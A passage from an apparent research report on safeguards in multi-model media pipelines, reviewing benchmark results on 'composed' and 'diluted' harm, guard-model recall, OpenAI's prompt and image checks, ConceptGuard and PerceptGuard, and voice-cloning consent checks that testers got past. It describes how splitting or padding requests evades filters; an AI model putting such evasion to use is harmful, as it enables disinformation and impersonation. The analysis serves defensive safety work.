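| Composed harm, three inputs | 200 | 77.5% | 44.5% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Composed harm, four inputs | 50 | 60.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | – |

Seedance did much better than the open models, largely because it refused 3,804 requests, just over a third of the total. The open models made a video for every request. Of the videos Seedance did make, 52% were harmful.

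Across all combinations, Seedance also produced a harmful video for 45% of requests that included text, compared with 17% of those that didn't. Its filters may block more of the requests without text, or the model may be worse at inferring what the user wants from pictures and sounds alone.

Across the three composed rows, LTX-2 made a harmful video for about 84% of requests and Seedance for about 29%, both slightly below their rates for the whole test. Seedance's rate rose steeply with the number of inputs, from 24% with two to 74% with four, while LTX-2's fell. The 74% figure comes from only 50 requests and could easily be off by ten points, but the rise is too large to be due to chance alone. More complex requests may be harder for a weaker model to interpret, while giving a stronger one more information about what the user wants.

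### What existing guards caught

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether eight existing guards would flag the requests before any video existed. Each guard received only the media it can process. If it could not read any part of a request, the researchers counted a miss. To separate these misses from classification errors, the table also shows recall for the requests each guard could read.

The last column covers 725 of the 1,450 composed requests, those in which the harm emerges from the order of events.

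| Guard | Media it reads | Recall, all requests | Recall, requests it could read | Recall, composed requests that depend on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 35.5% | 58.5% | 22.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 32.1% | 52.8% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Guard | Text, pictures | 33.9% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| SingGuard | Text, pictures | 59.6% | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| Shieldstral | Text, pictures | 40.1% | 45.4% | 19.6% |
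| SafeWatch | Video, text | 9.7% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | All four | 61.3% | 61.3% | 48.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 71.5% | 71.5% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-Omni and GuardReasoner-Omni missed about half of these composed requests, even though they received every input. When the harmful aim was explicit, they caught 74% and 86% of requests, respectively. This difference can't be attributed to composition alone, because every composed request in the test is also classed as disguised, while every explicit request has at least one harmful input.

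Results from YuFeng-XGuard, a text-only guard, give another reason for caution about the composed set. Of the 725 requests in the last column, 400 include text, and the guard flagged about 236 of these even though the reviewers had judged the texts harmless on their own. Either the guard flags sensitive subjects too readily, or the reviewers missed harm in some of the texts. The value of k depends on who does the judging, and a strict component maker might put some of these requests in the diluted group.

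Guards also wrongly flag harmless combinations. Of 550 tested, Qwen3-Omni flagged 10% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24%. The researchers made these combinations by removing the harmful parts from harmful requests, so an ordinary kettle advert would probably cause fewer false alarms. Five existing guards wrongly flagged between 56% and 78% of a second set, made up of 428 pairs of picture and text in which one part may look dangerous but the whole is harmless, as in some fictional scenes. PerceptGuard, a new guard from the same researchers, did better on both sets.

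### Adding harmless inputs

Diluted harm is far more common in the test than composed harm. A paired experiment on diluted harm started with 100 explicit requests, each with one harmful input and one harmless one. A second harmless input and a third were then added, while the harmful input stayed unchanged.

Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79% to 70% and then to 60%, while GuardReasoner-Omni's fell from 73% to 59% and then to 56%. Since the harmful material never changed, the harmless additions must have made it harder for these guards to detect. One possible reason is that a guard assesses the request as a whole, and the harmless content makes the whole seem less harmful.

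Adding harmless inputs did not make the videos reliably safer. H3 produced a harmful video for 79% of the requests with one harmless input and 83% of those with three. Seedance's rate rose from 30% to 36%. Only LTX-2's rate fell, from 97% to 86%.

Unlike the guards that got worse, SingGuard flagged a larger share of the requests it could read at the end (70%) than at the start (56%). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because it could read only 75 of the 100 requests at the start.

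A typical advert has many more than four parts, and nearly all of them are harmless. If the same effect holds there, a guard checking the complete advert could miss a harmful voice-over that it would have flagged if given the voice-over alone. Integrators therefore have a reason to check the parts as well as the whole, even though the extra checks produce more false alarms.

### AI judges missed much of the harm

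Because watching 32,592 videos is slow, Jiang and colleagues first tried using three AI models as judges, one each from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao families. All three models agreed on only 62% of the videos, while the human experts were unanimous on 96%.

The AI judges also found less harm, rating 49% of the videos harmful by majority vote, compared with 76% for the experts. The researchers examined the errors and found that the judges had overlooked harm that sound and picture conveyed together, as well as harmful words and symbols within the frames. Automatic scoring therefore tends to miss harm that comes from the combination.

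This affects how reliable other studies are, because the SafeGen-Bench scores and most of the Genflow Ad Studio results come from an AI judge. An integrator that uses a similar model to approve finished adverts may have the same blind spot.

### UniSAFE and the effect of splitting a request

None of these figures show whether a model is more likely to do something harmful when a user splits the request into parts. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this. It tests 15 models that can read and generate more than one medium, but only with text and pictures.

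The researchers wrote 6,802 scenarios in which each part seems safe and only the combination is unsafe. They turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into four tasks for the model: drawing the picture from text, editing an existing picture, combining two pictures according to an instruction, and reaching the result over four rounds of editing. They also turned each of 1,226 descriptions of harmful text into three tasks.

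The harmful goal is the same across a set of tasks, so differences in the results should come mainly from the form of the request. The table shows how often the five models that can combine two pictures produced harmful results.

| Model | Picture from text | Editing one picture | Combining two pictures | Four rounds of editing | Text from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
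| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 43.1% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 49.8% |

For GPT-5, combining two pictures raised the rate of harmful results by about eight percentage points compared with a written request. For Gemini 2.5, combining pictures did not raise the rate, but editing over several rounds raised it by about ten points. Splitting the request therefore made a fairly modest difference for both commercial models.

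The three open models showed the opposite pattern: they were most likely to produce something harmful when the request was simplest. The most likely explanation is that they are not good enough at the harder tasks to carry out a harmful request, just as Gen-3 Turbo often failed to follow instructions in SafeGen-Bench. If so, their advantage will disappear as they improve. Lee and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have higher rates of harmful output, but they compared only four models.

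GPT-5's rate was more than four times higher for pictures than for text. When GPT-5 declined a text task, it usually wrote the refusal itself. For pictures, both commercial models refused only when a surrounding system blocked the request. The rate may be higher for pictures because the safety training that works for GPT-5's written answers doesn't carry over to them, so they rely more on filters.

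Lee and colleagues also relied on AI judges, but theirs seem to have been more dependable. On a sample, the average scores of three judges correlated with those of human raters at 0.962. The difference from *Multi2AV-Safety* may be largely because still pictures, unlike its videos, have no soundtrack to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 both date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

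### One generator is not a pipeline

An important limitation of all these tests is that they give several inputs to one generator, whereas an orchestrating layer divides the work among models from different firms. In the tests, the generator's maker receives every input and could in principle judge the whole request. In the Northgate example, the maker of the image model receives a request for a picture of a school and never learns about the voice.

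The guard results are therefore closer to what an integrator could achieve than to what a component maker could. GuardReasoner-Omni's recall of 71.5% depends on its receiving all the inputs together. A component maker whose filter receives only one harmless part has no harm to detect, and a filter that flagged that part would also have to flag the same request from thousands of ordinary customers.

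The generator results do not carry over directly to pipelines either. A generator can follow a request incorrectly and make something harmless by accident. Editing software combines a picture, a recording and a caption exactly as instructed, and it usually has no filter. Once the three Northgate parts exist, the misleading video is almost certain to follow. However, every request in the main tests was harmful by design, so the results do not measure how often composed harm occurs among the ordinary adverts and explainers that make up most of the work.

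A few studies are closer to real pipelines. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people could use two models together to produce harmful results, including explicit images, at much higher rates than with either model alone. The study did not combine pictures, speech and text into one work. In a test task from *ToolSafe* (2026), an agent is instructed to make a picture of two fictional politicians, turn it into a video and post the video as real. This involves a chain of generators, but the deception is explicit in the instruction, so a guard could catch it by reading one sentence.

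*VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested complete pipelines by giving 48 combinations of agent and language model the same generation tools and the same five briefs for short dramas, for a total of 240 runs. It measured whether the agents delivered every episode at the right length, whether the films had basic defects, and whether the agents reported their work honestly, but not whether the films were harmful.

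No published study appears to have run picture, speech and video models from different firms in one pipeline and measured the harm that arises only when their outputs are combined. Researchers have recognised the need for one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system as configured for its users, because agents that pass their individual tests can still fail together. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), a survey of software that controls image and video tools, lists safety as an open problem once that software can carry out operations itself.

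Such a test would have to record what each component maker's filter received and blocked, and what the orchestrating layer did after a refusal. It would also need harmless briefs, to measure false alarms and check whether a pipeline ever produces composed harm that nobody asked for. *VAHBench* suggests running the pipelines is feasible. Judging the results would probably take longer, since people would have to watch the finished films.

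## What safeguards at each layer can see and catch

Until somebody tests a whole pipeline in that way, most evidence about safeguards will still come from tests of single products and single guard models. A firm can act at five points: when it trains a model, when someone supplies a real person's voice or face, when a prompt arrives, when a model produces an output, and when the composite work is finished. Only the component maker controls the original training.

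### Training the model

A model's developer can leave harmful material out of the training data so that the model is less able to reproduce it. OpenAI does some of this for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the image product it released in September. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a public report on the product's risks and safeguards, the company filters out some personal information and uses classifiers to help exclude explicit material, including sexual content involving minors.

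Training can also change how a model responds to a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which a reasoning model works on the request before the product makes a picture. OpenAI trained that model to turn a harmful request into a harmless one and carry out the harmless version.

Filtering the training data affects the model's weights, so the benefit remains when another firm uses the model, although someone who downloads the weights may be able to undo it by fine-tuning. Rewriting requests is a less durable safeguard, because an integrator that writes its image prompts with its own language model would probably lose it.

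Filtering training data and reworking requests both do little about composed harm. A maker could not remove schools and polling stations from the training data without spoiling the model for news sites and election offices, and a request for a picture of Northgate Primary School contains nothing harmful to rework.

### Consent to use a voice or a face

Many composite works copy a real person's voice or face. The maker of a voice-cloning model receives a recording of the speaker, so it can try to check that the speaker agreed.

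In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked users to tick a box saying that the speaker had given permission. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the testers could easily use these products to clone a voice from publicly available audio.

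The other two companies had stricter requirements. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a voice clone from another service.

Such clones are easy to get. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* tested eight tools in 2024, including Descript and the video editor Veed, which also made users read a script. The reporters switched on the microphone and had a different cloning tool read the script. Veed called this "an unrealistic use case", because anyone who already had a clone would have no reason to make another. That may be true of a fraudster who only wants a recording, but someone using a pipeline may need the voice in the tool that edits the video.

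Some companies also block the voices of well-known people. In a test that Michigan Public (2024) reported, ElevenLabs refused to clone the voices of American and British politicians but generated those of politicians from continental Europe. Its list at the time covered only candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, so a list of this kind would not protect Northgate's mayor.

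Better checks exist, but companies tend to reserve them for their more expensive services. *Alania-2* (2026), a November report on a Turkish speech model, describes two kinds of clone. For a professional clone, the speaker must read a text live, and software checks that the voice matches. For an instant clone, the company relies on the user's statement that the speaker agreed. In 2024 ElevenLabs likewise included voice verification in its $99-a-month service but not in the $5 one. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a stricter rule that the software makes a clone only after the speaker has expressly agreed.

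The products in the Consumer Reports test may have improved since then, but *VIPBench* (2026) suggests that cloning a voice without the speaker's involvement remains possible. It used a single commercial system to make most of its clones of 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts. However, the study examined how listeners perceive cloned voices, and the researchers worked under an approved ethics protocol, so their experience may not match an ordinary customer's.

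OpenAI has loosened the rules on real people's faces in its video product, Sora. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through their own accounts. Those who opted in could withdraw permission at any time, and could view and delete any video that used their likeness, including other users' drafts. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could also upload photographs of family and friends after declaring that those people agreed. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to videos made from these photographs, but the people pictured did not have to opt in themselves.

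An orchestrating layer makes such declarations even less reliable. The component maker's customer is the integrator, whose software could send the declaration automatically with every request. The maker would then be relying on a firm that may never have dealt with the speaker.

Real consent also covers only certain uses. A mayor who agreed to narrate a museum tour has not agreed to announce that a polling station is closed. If the Northgate video uses a stock voice, nobody needs to check a speaker's consent.

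### OpenAI's checks on prompts and pictures

A component maker, a hosting service or an integrator can check each prompt and each output. OpenAI's image products show how these checks combine when one company owns every layer.

In Images 2.5, a language model first checks whether the user's request breaks OpenAI's policies. If it does, the request never reaches the image model. A second model, the safety reasoning model, then examines the text together with any pictures the user supplied, because a harmless instruction may be harmful when applied to a particular photograph. The safety reasoning model also examines the generated picture before the user sees it, and can block it.

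OpenAI tested a similar arrangement for Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader identified which pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI measured how many of those each check caught. It ran the prompts in both the ordinary "instant" mode and thinking mode, and repeated them in thinking mode to collect enough forbidden pictures.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
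|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Having both checks was clearly worthwhile. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of them. If the two checks' errors had been independent, about 2.9% of the forbidden pictures would have got past both. In practice 3.9% did, so the prompt check added nearly as much as an independent one would have.

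The checks had lower recall in thinking mode, but forbidden pictures that got through made up almost the same share of all pictures in both modes. The reasoning model had already turned many harmful requests into harmless ones, and the remaining cases were probably harder to recognise. A guard's recall therefore depends on which cases reach it, so an integrator can't assume that a maker's recall figure will hold for its own prompts.

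For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that users would have received a forbidden picture in 1.09% of tests with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same prompts, but the differences could be due to chance. The Images 2.0 figure is about twice what it was in April, which suggests that the September test was harder. OpenAI wrote the prompts to defeat its safeguards, so ordinary users should receive forbidden pictures much less often.

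For the better-performing version, the rate was 0.35% for political pictures and 2.86% for pictures that help with wrongdoing. But OpenAI judged each picture alone, so a realistic picture of a school with a "polling station" sign would reasonably have counted as safe.

Neither card gives a false-positive rate. An integrator therefore can't tell from them how often the checks would interrupt an ordinary job.

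### Frames and speech in Sora 2

OpenAI published figures on how well its safeguards worked for Sora 2, which made video with sound. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI checked the prompt first, then ran safety models on frames from the finished video, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. To test these checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people who had tried to defeat the safeguards. It ran the prompts through a version of the video model meant to comply with every request, then measured how well the checks sorted the results.

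The checks blocked between 95.1% (violence) and 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos, depending on the category. They also wrongly blocked between 0.9% (extremism and hate) and 5.4% (self-harm) of harmless videos. Self-harm had both the highest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate, as one would expect from a strict threshold.

A check on the transcript alone could not show whether the speaker sounded like the mayor or whether there was a gunshot in the background, because a transcript contains only the words. OpenAI acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. It also conceded that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect, which is true of the Northgate video.

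According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, Sora's web and mobile versions closed on 26 April 2026, and the closing date for the interface that other firms used is 24 September 2026. The figures are therefore mainly useful as a rare published measurement of both kinds of error in a video product.

### When another firm calls the model

Some of these safeguards depend on the maker's own app, while others can still work when another firm calls the model through an API or downloads it.

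| Safeguard | In the maker's own app | Through an interface | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless fine-tuning undoes it |
| Checks on prompts and outputs | Yes | If the maker runs them there | Only if the integrator or a host adds them |
| Stricter limits for children | Yes | Only if the integrator identifies child users | Only if the integrator adds them |
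| Opt-in through the person's own account | Yes | Only if the integrator arranges it | Only if the integrator arranges it |
| Suspending an abusive user | Yes | The maker can usually suspend only the integrator | No |

OpenAI says it scanned Sora 2's inputs and outputs for child sexual abuse material, including those of business and API customers, unless a customer met strict criteria for an exemption. For Images 2.5, it also applies an invisible watermark to pictures that customers make through its API. The system cards do not specify which other checks apply to these customers, or how strictly. Some model makers let customers adjust their filters, so the checks can differ between integrators.

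The same check may work less well through an API than in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has the user's own words and the earlier conversation. An integrator's software instead sends a prompt written by another language model, perhaps with the revealing details removed. Repeated misuse is also harder to spot, because an abusive user's requests arrive mixed with those of the integrator's other customers. Suspending the integrator's account would cut off all its customers.

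### One model in two products

Ideally, researchers would compare the same component model inside two companies' products, and an early test came close to this. *Fake Image Factories*, published in March 2024 by the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that four image products created election disinformation in 41% of cases in a test using 40 prompts. Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024) mentions pictures of President Biden in a hospital bed and of election workers smashing voting machines.

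Two of the four products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator, used the same model, DALL-E 3, at the time. According to Sumability's *AI Image Generators Face Scrutiny Over Potential to Spread Election Disinformation*, both blocked requests for pictures of candidates. This shared result doesn't show whether the two companies relied on a safeguard that came with the model or each added its own.

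The two modes of Images 2.0 are a closer comparison in one respect, because OpenAI ran the same prompts in both. Adding a reasoning model cut the share of forbidden pictures from 22.0% to 6.7% before any output check. Both modes belong to the same company, so the result does not show how two firms' policies differ. But it suggests that an integrator's choice of language model, and the instructions it gives that model, could greatly affect how often someone else's image model produces something harmful.

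### How false alarms add up

Integrators have a commercial reason to want weaker checks on the component models. The kettle advert has ten parts, and the job needs 40 calls if quality checks lead the software to make each part four times on average. If each call goes through one safety check that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, the checks would interrupt about 55% of harmless jobs at least once (1 − 0.98^40).

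The 2% is an assumption, but it lies within the range OpenAI reported for Sora 2. The checks would interrupt about 30% of harmless jobs at the lowest rate in that range, 0.9%, and about 89% at the highest, 5.4%. Ordinary adverts would probably be wrongly flagged less often than OpenAI's harmless test videos, because those came from attempts to defeat the safeguards.

To interrupt no more than 5% of harmless 40-call jobs, a check could wrongly block only about one call in 780. A model maker whose customers mostly request single pictures has little reason to aim for that, because someone refused one harmless picture can try again and may hardly notice.

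An integrator's software could automatically retry every blocked call, but this weakens the filter against harmful requests. The integrator can instead ask the model's maker for a looser filter, which is easier to justify if the integrator also checks the whole job with a guard that can assess its parts in combination.

### ConceptGuard

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard for video models that take a starting picture and a written instruction. Its first stage detects risk, and its second changes the request so that the video comes out harmless.

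To detect risk, ConceptGuard converts the picture and the text into lists of 768 numbers, so that similar meanings have similar numbers. It processes each list in light of the other and calculates how much weight to give each, then compares the combined result with 200 unsafe concepts, such as shooting and self-harm. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the second stage begins.

The second stage takes the 15 closest concepts and finds the words in the instruction most related to them. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, **t**. ConceptGuard removes the part of **t** that corresponds to the unsafe concepts, so the model receives **t** − P**t**, where P is the operation that picks out that part. It does this only in the early steps of generation, when the video takes its general shape. A separate model edits the starting picture to remove the most closely matching concept.

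Ma, Cai and colleagues report 97.6% overall accuracy on their own test set, compared with 91.1% for a much larger general-purpose model. On a second set they had not used for training, accuracy was 96.0%. They also generated videos from 100 unsafe prompts. An AI judge rated 90% of the videos harmful without a guard and 10% with the complete system. When only the picture was edited, the judge rated 62% harmful, because the written instruction still steered the video towards the unsafe subject.

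However, ConceptGuard's tests don't include composed harm, because in every harmful case the picture, the text or both were unsafe on their own. The guard may be able to recognise a harmful combination of two harmless parts, but the 97.6% figure doesn't measure that. ConceptGuard's 200 concepts also come from four broad categories (sexual content, violence, hate and illegal goods or acts), so content that misleads voters would probably fall outside them.

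Not every firm could use the whole system. An integrator that receives both the picture and the text could run the first stage. The second stage changes the numbers inside the video model, so it could be added only by a firm that controls the model, such as its maker or an integrator that has downloaded the weights.

If ConceptGuard silently changed a request and the video no longer matched the script, a quality check in the orchestrating layer might reject the video and rewrite the prompt to restore what ConceptGuard had removed. The maker would therefore need to tell the integrator's software that the request had been altered for safety reasons.

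### PerceptGuard

Jiang and colleagues built PerceptGuard in response to their Multi2AV-Safety results. It takes text, pictures, audio and video together and gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 counted as harmful. It can do this without first writing out its reasoning, which makes it fast enough to consider running on every job.

During training, PerceptGuard scores the whole request and each part alone. Jiang and colleagues penalise it if the scores break any of three rules. In these rules, r_J is the joint risk (the score for the whole request), and r_max is the highest score for any single part.

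- **Composed harm:** r_J must be at least r_max + 0.2.
- **Diluted harm with one harmful part:** r_J must be no more than 0.05 below that part's score.
- **Harmless parts with a harmless whole:** r_J must be no more than 0.05 above r_max.

Suppose PerceptGuard scores the Northgate picture at 0.05, the voice at 0.10 and the caption at 0.05. As a training example of composed harm, the combination would need to score at least 0.30. If it scored 0.12, the penalty would be 0.18, the size of the shortfall. Without the rule for harmless combinations, a guard could satisfy the composed-harm rule by treating every combination as dangerous.

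A score of 0.30 is still below the 0.5 threshold, so the composed-harm rule doesn't guarantee that the guard will flag the video. Jiang and colleagues therefore also train the guard in the usual way, on complete requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Trained on labels alone, the guard had a recall of 71.4% on the test. Adding the three rules raised this to 76.2%. Training the guard to explain its judgements raised it to 82.2%, and training it to recognise how a request disguises its aim raised it to 86.06%.

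The best existing guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, reached 71.5%. PerceptGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were about equal on requests with an explicit harmful aim. PerceptGuard's advantage came from disguised requests, including the composed ones that depend on the order of events. It caught 92% of those, compared with 52% for GuardReasoner-Omni. But it caught fewer of the requests that combined a picture with a video, 74% compared with 78%.

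PerceptGuard also wrongly flagged 47 of 550 harmless combinations (8.55%). On the harder set of 428 harmless pairs, its false-positive rate was 42.5%, which an integrator that makes thrillers or crime documentaries would find hard to accept.

The same researchers designed the test and PerceptGuard, and they trained PerceptGuard on the categories of disguise that the test contains, so its recall could be lower on disguised requests written by other people. PerceptGuard caught 99% of harmful requests in another group's test of combined media, but the version trained on labels alone did equally well there.

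These figures also describe requests, before any video exists. An integrator could give PerceptGuard the finished picture, voice and caption just before joining them, as though they were a user's inputs. That seems sensible, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure it.

### Rare harm and many flags

Suppose an integrator handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. PerceptGuard, with a recall of 86.06%, would catch about 86 of the harmful jobs and miss about 14. It would also flag about 8,540 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, given its false-positive rate of 8.55%, so only about 1% of the flagged jobs would be harmful.

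These are not predictions, because nobody knows what share of real jobs is harmful, and ordinary adverts would probably cause fewer false alarms than the test's harmless combinations. But even if the guard wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless jobs, it would still raise 100 false alarms for every 86 harmful jobs it caught.

An integrator that blocked every flagged job would turn away thousands of honest customers. Having people review the flagged jobs would take about 430 hours, at three minutes each. The integrator could send flagged jobs to a slower and more accurate guard first, or limit human review to subjects where a mistake would be serious, such as elections and medicine, but either choice would let some harmful jobs through.

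### Checking the finished work

The integrator can check the finished work, including its captions and the order of its shots, before delivering it. A publishing platform can run its own check before showing the work to the public. Neither check covers later edits, and only the platform can consider where and when the work appears.

How much harm the check catches depends on who or what does the judging. The three AI judges that Jiang and colleagues tried missed much of the harm that human experts found, and their ratings differed widely. A Gemini model from Google rated 38% of the videos harmful, ByteDance's Doubao 49% and Alibaba's Qwen 58%. Two integrators that each reported an AI check on every finished video could therefore be applying very different standards.

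The experts were trained for this task. They made a single judgement about each complete video, considering whether the speech changed the meaning of what was on screen and whether successive events were harmful in combination. They also knew what harm each request was meant to produce. An integrator could give an AI judge similar instructions, but the judge would seldom know in advance which harm to look for.

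PerceptGuard can also judge some outputs. On a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, it averaged 75% for outputs and 89% for requests. The outputs were written answers and speech, not finished videos, so its accuracy on a complete advert is unknown.

Unlike a publishing platform, an integrator can also draw on the brief, the script, the prompts and any refusals. Before joining the parts of the Northgate video, its software could ask the user who had announced the closure. A dishonest user could lie, but the integrator would then have a claim it could check with the school or the election office.

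## Kinds of responsibility and the arguments for each layer

An integrator may be able to check a suspicious video with a school or an election office, but that doesn't settle whether it has to, or who should answer for the video if nobody checks. "Responsible" has several meanings, and two people can disagree about a pipeline simply because one means blame and the other means paying for the damage.

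### Five senses of responsibility

Suppose the kettle advert shows a woman pouring water into the kettle while it is switched on and steaming. A viewer copies her and is burned. The script specified only "a woman filling the kettle", and the video model added the steam. The integrator had promised to check adverts for unsafe use of products, but its guard model scanned the clip and did not detect the danger. An employee at the advertising agency noticed the danger but released the advert anyway to meet a deadline. The kettle manufacturer knew nothing of this, but had agreed to pay for injuries that its advertising caused.

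| Sense | The question it answers | A party it falls on here |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose action or product helped to bring it about? | The maker of the video model |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Who ought to have taken steps beforehand? | The integrator |
| Deserving blame | Who did wrong, knowingly or carelessly? | The agency's employee |
| Owing an explanation | Who must give an account of what happened? | The integrator, which holds the records |
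| Owing compensation | Who must pay for the injury? | The manufacturer |

More than one party can fit a row. The agency, for instance, also helped to cause the burn by releasing the advert. A party can fit one row without fitting another. The integrator had a duty to check, but it doesn't deserve blame for the miss if its check was as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The manufacturer has to pay even though it did nothing wrong.

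According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and discussing only who must pay overlooks other useful parts of the idea. One is the duty to explain, often called accountability. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat it as an arrangement in which one party accounts for its actions to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as forward-looking, although it may lead to punishment later. A firm that knows it may have to answer questions has a reason to keep records from the start.

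Most of the argument about orchestrated media concerns the duty to prevent harm, because that duty affects what a firm has to build.

### Many hands and the accountability horizon

Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty in government, the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official by what they caused and chose, and then examining their excuses. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible.

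The same approach works for a pipeline. The maker of the image model in the Northgate video would be making a weak excuse if it argued that the integrator could have used another model, since a getaway driver is still at fault if other drivers were available. It would have a much stronger excuse if it argued that it didn't know what the picture was for, unless it had deliberately avoided finding out.

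The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues recount, she pointed out that computer systems usually come from organisations and may include components from elsewhere. Many hands was one of her four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, people's habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) examined whether all four still applied to machine learning.

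Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has changed since then. A software company in the 1990s might have built another firm's code into its own product. Now the supplier often provides the component as a service, so several firms control parts of a working system at the same time.

Each firm also has what Cobbe and colleagues call an accountability horizon, the point in the supply chain beyond which it cannot see. A firm generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with in turn. The kettle manufacturer knows its advertising agency and may know which integrator the agency uses, but it probably doesn't know who made the speech model.

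This makes it hard to assess risks in advance. A good assessment requires knowing how the model was made and how people will use it, and often no single firm knows both. The chain may also differ from one job to the next. If the orchestrating layer switches to another video model when a shot keeps failing, nobody can list the firms involved until the job is finished.

Cobbe and colleagues don't conclude that every firm is equally responsible. Some provide only supporting services that hardly affect the outcome. Firms also differ in bargaining power. A large supplier with many customers depends little on any one of them, while a customer may depend on the supplier for its whole product. A small integrator that asks how a maker tests its filters may therefore get no answer. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers could ask customers more about their identity and purposes, as banks do, but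 acknowledge that the accountability horizon is hard to overcome.

### How developers see their own part

The way a firm works can further limit how far along the supply chain it looks. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

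One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demos from existing components placed the final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. Even people close to the customer assigned responsibility to others. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company said that programme managers dealt with users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

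Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts. Modularity is very useful in a large project because it lets an engineer work on one part without understanding the others, but it also makes ignorance of the other parts look like good engineering. An orchestrating layer is modular in this way because it can replace one speech model with another without anyone at either firm discussing what the voice is for.

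The same developers behaved differently when they learned about the consequences of their work. One team was asked to analyse videos of garment workers, and a team member saw people in the footage working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the company's software unethically.

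Widder and Nafus therefore recommend building closer relationships between neighbours in the chain, each of whom knows something about the risks, rather than asking every developer to foresee every misuse. Their interviews are good evidence of how some developers think, but they can't show how common these attitudes are or how much harm results from them.

### Why warnings and instructions fail to travel

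Even a conscientious integrator may not learn about a risk in a model it uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, July 2026) gives three reasons. A supplier may know about a risk but withhold the information, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only when someone uses the finished system.

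More disclosure would help only with the risks a supplier already knows about. If the maker of a speech model found in testing that users could easily imitate politicians with it, the maker could warn its customers. But no speech company could have warned that the words "closed today" would become dangerous next to a picture it had never seen, because somebody would have to test the two together to find that risk.

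Reed and colleagues focus mainly on regulated firms that use AI, such as banks, rather than on media companies. Microsoft funded the research, but their conclusion that regulation should reach further up the supply chain doesn't obviously favour a large supplier.

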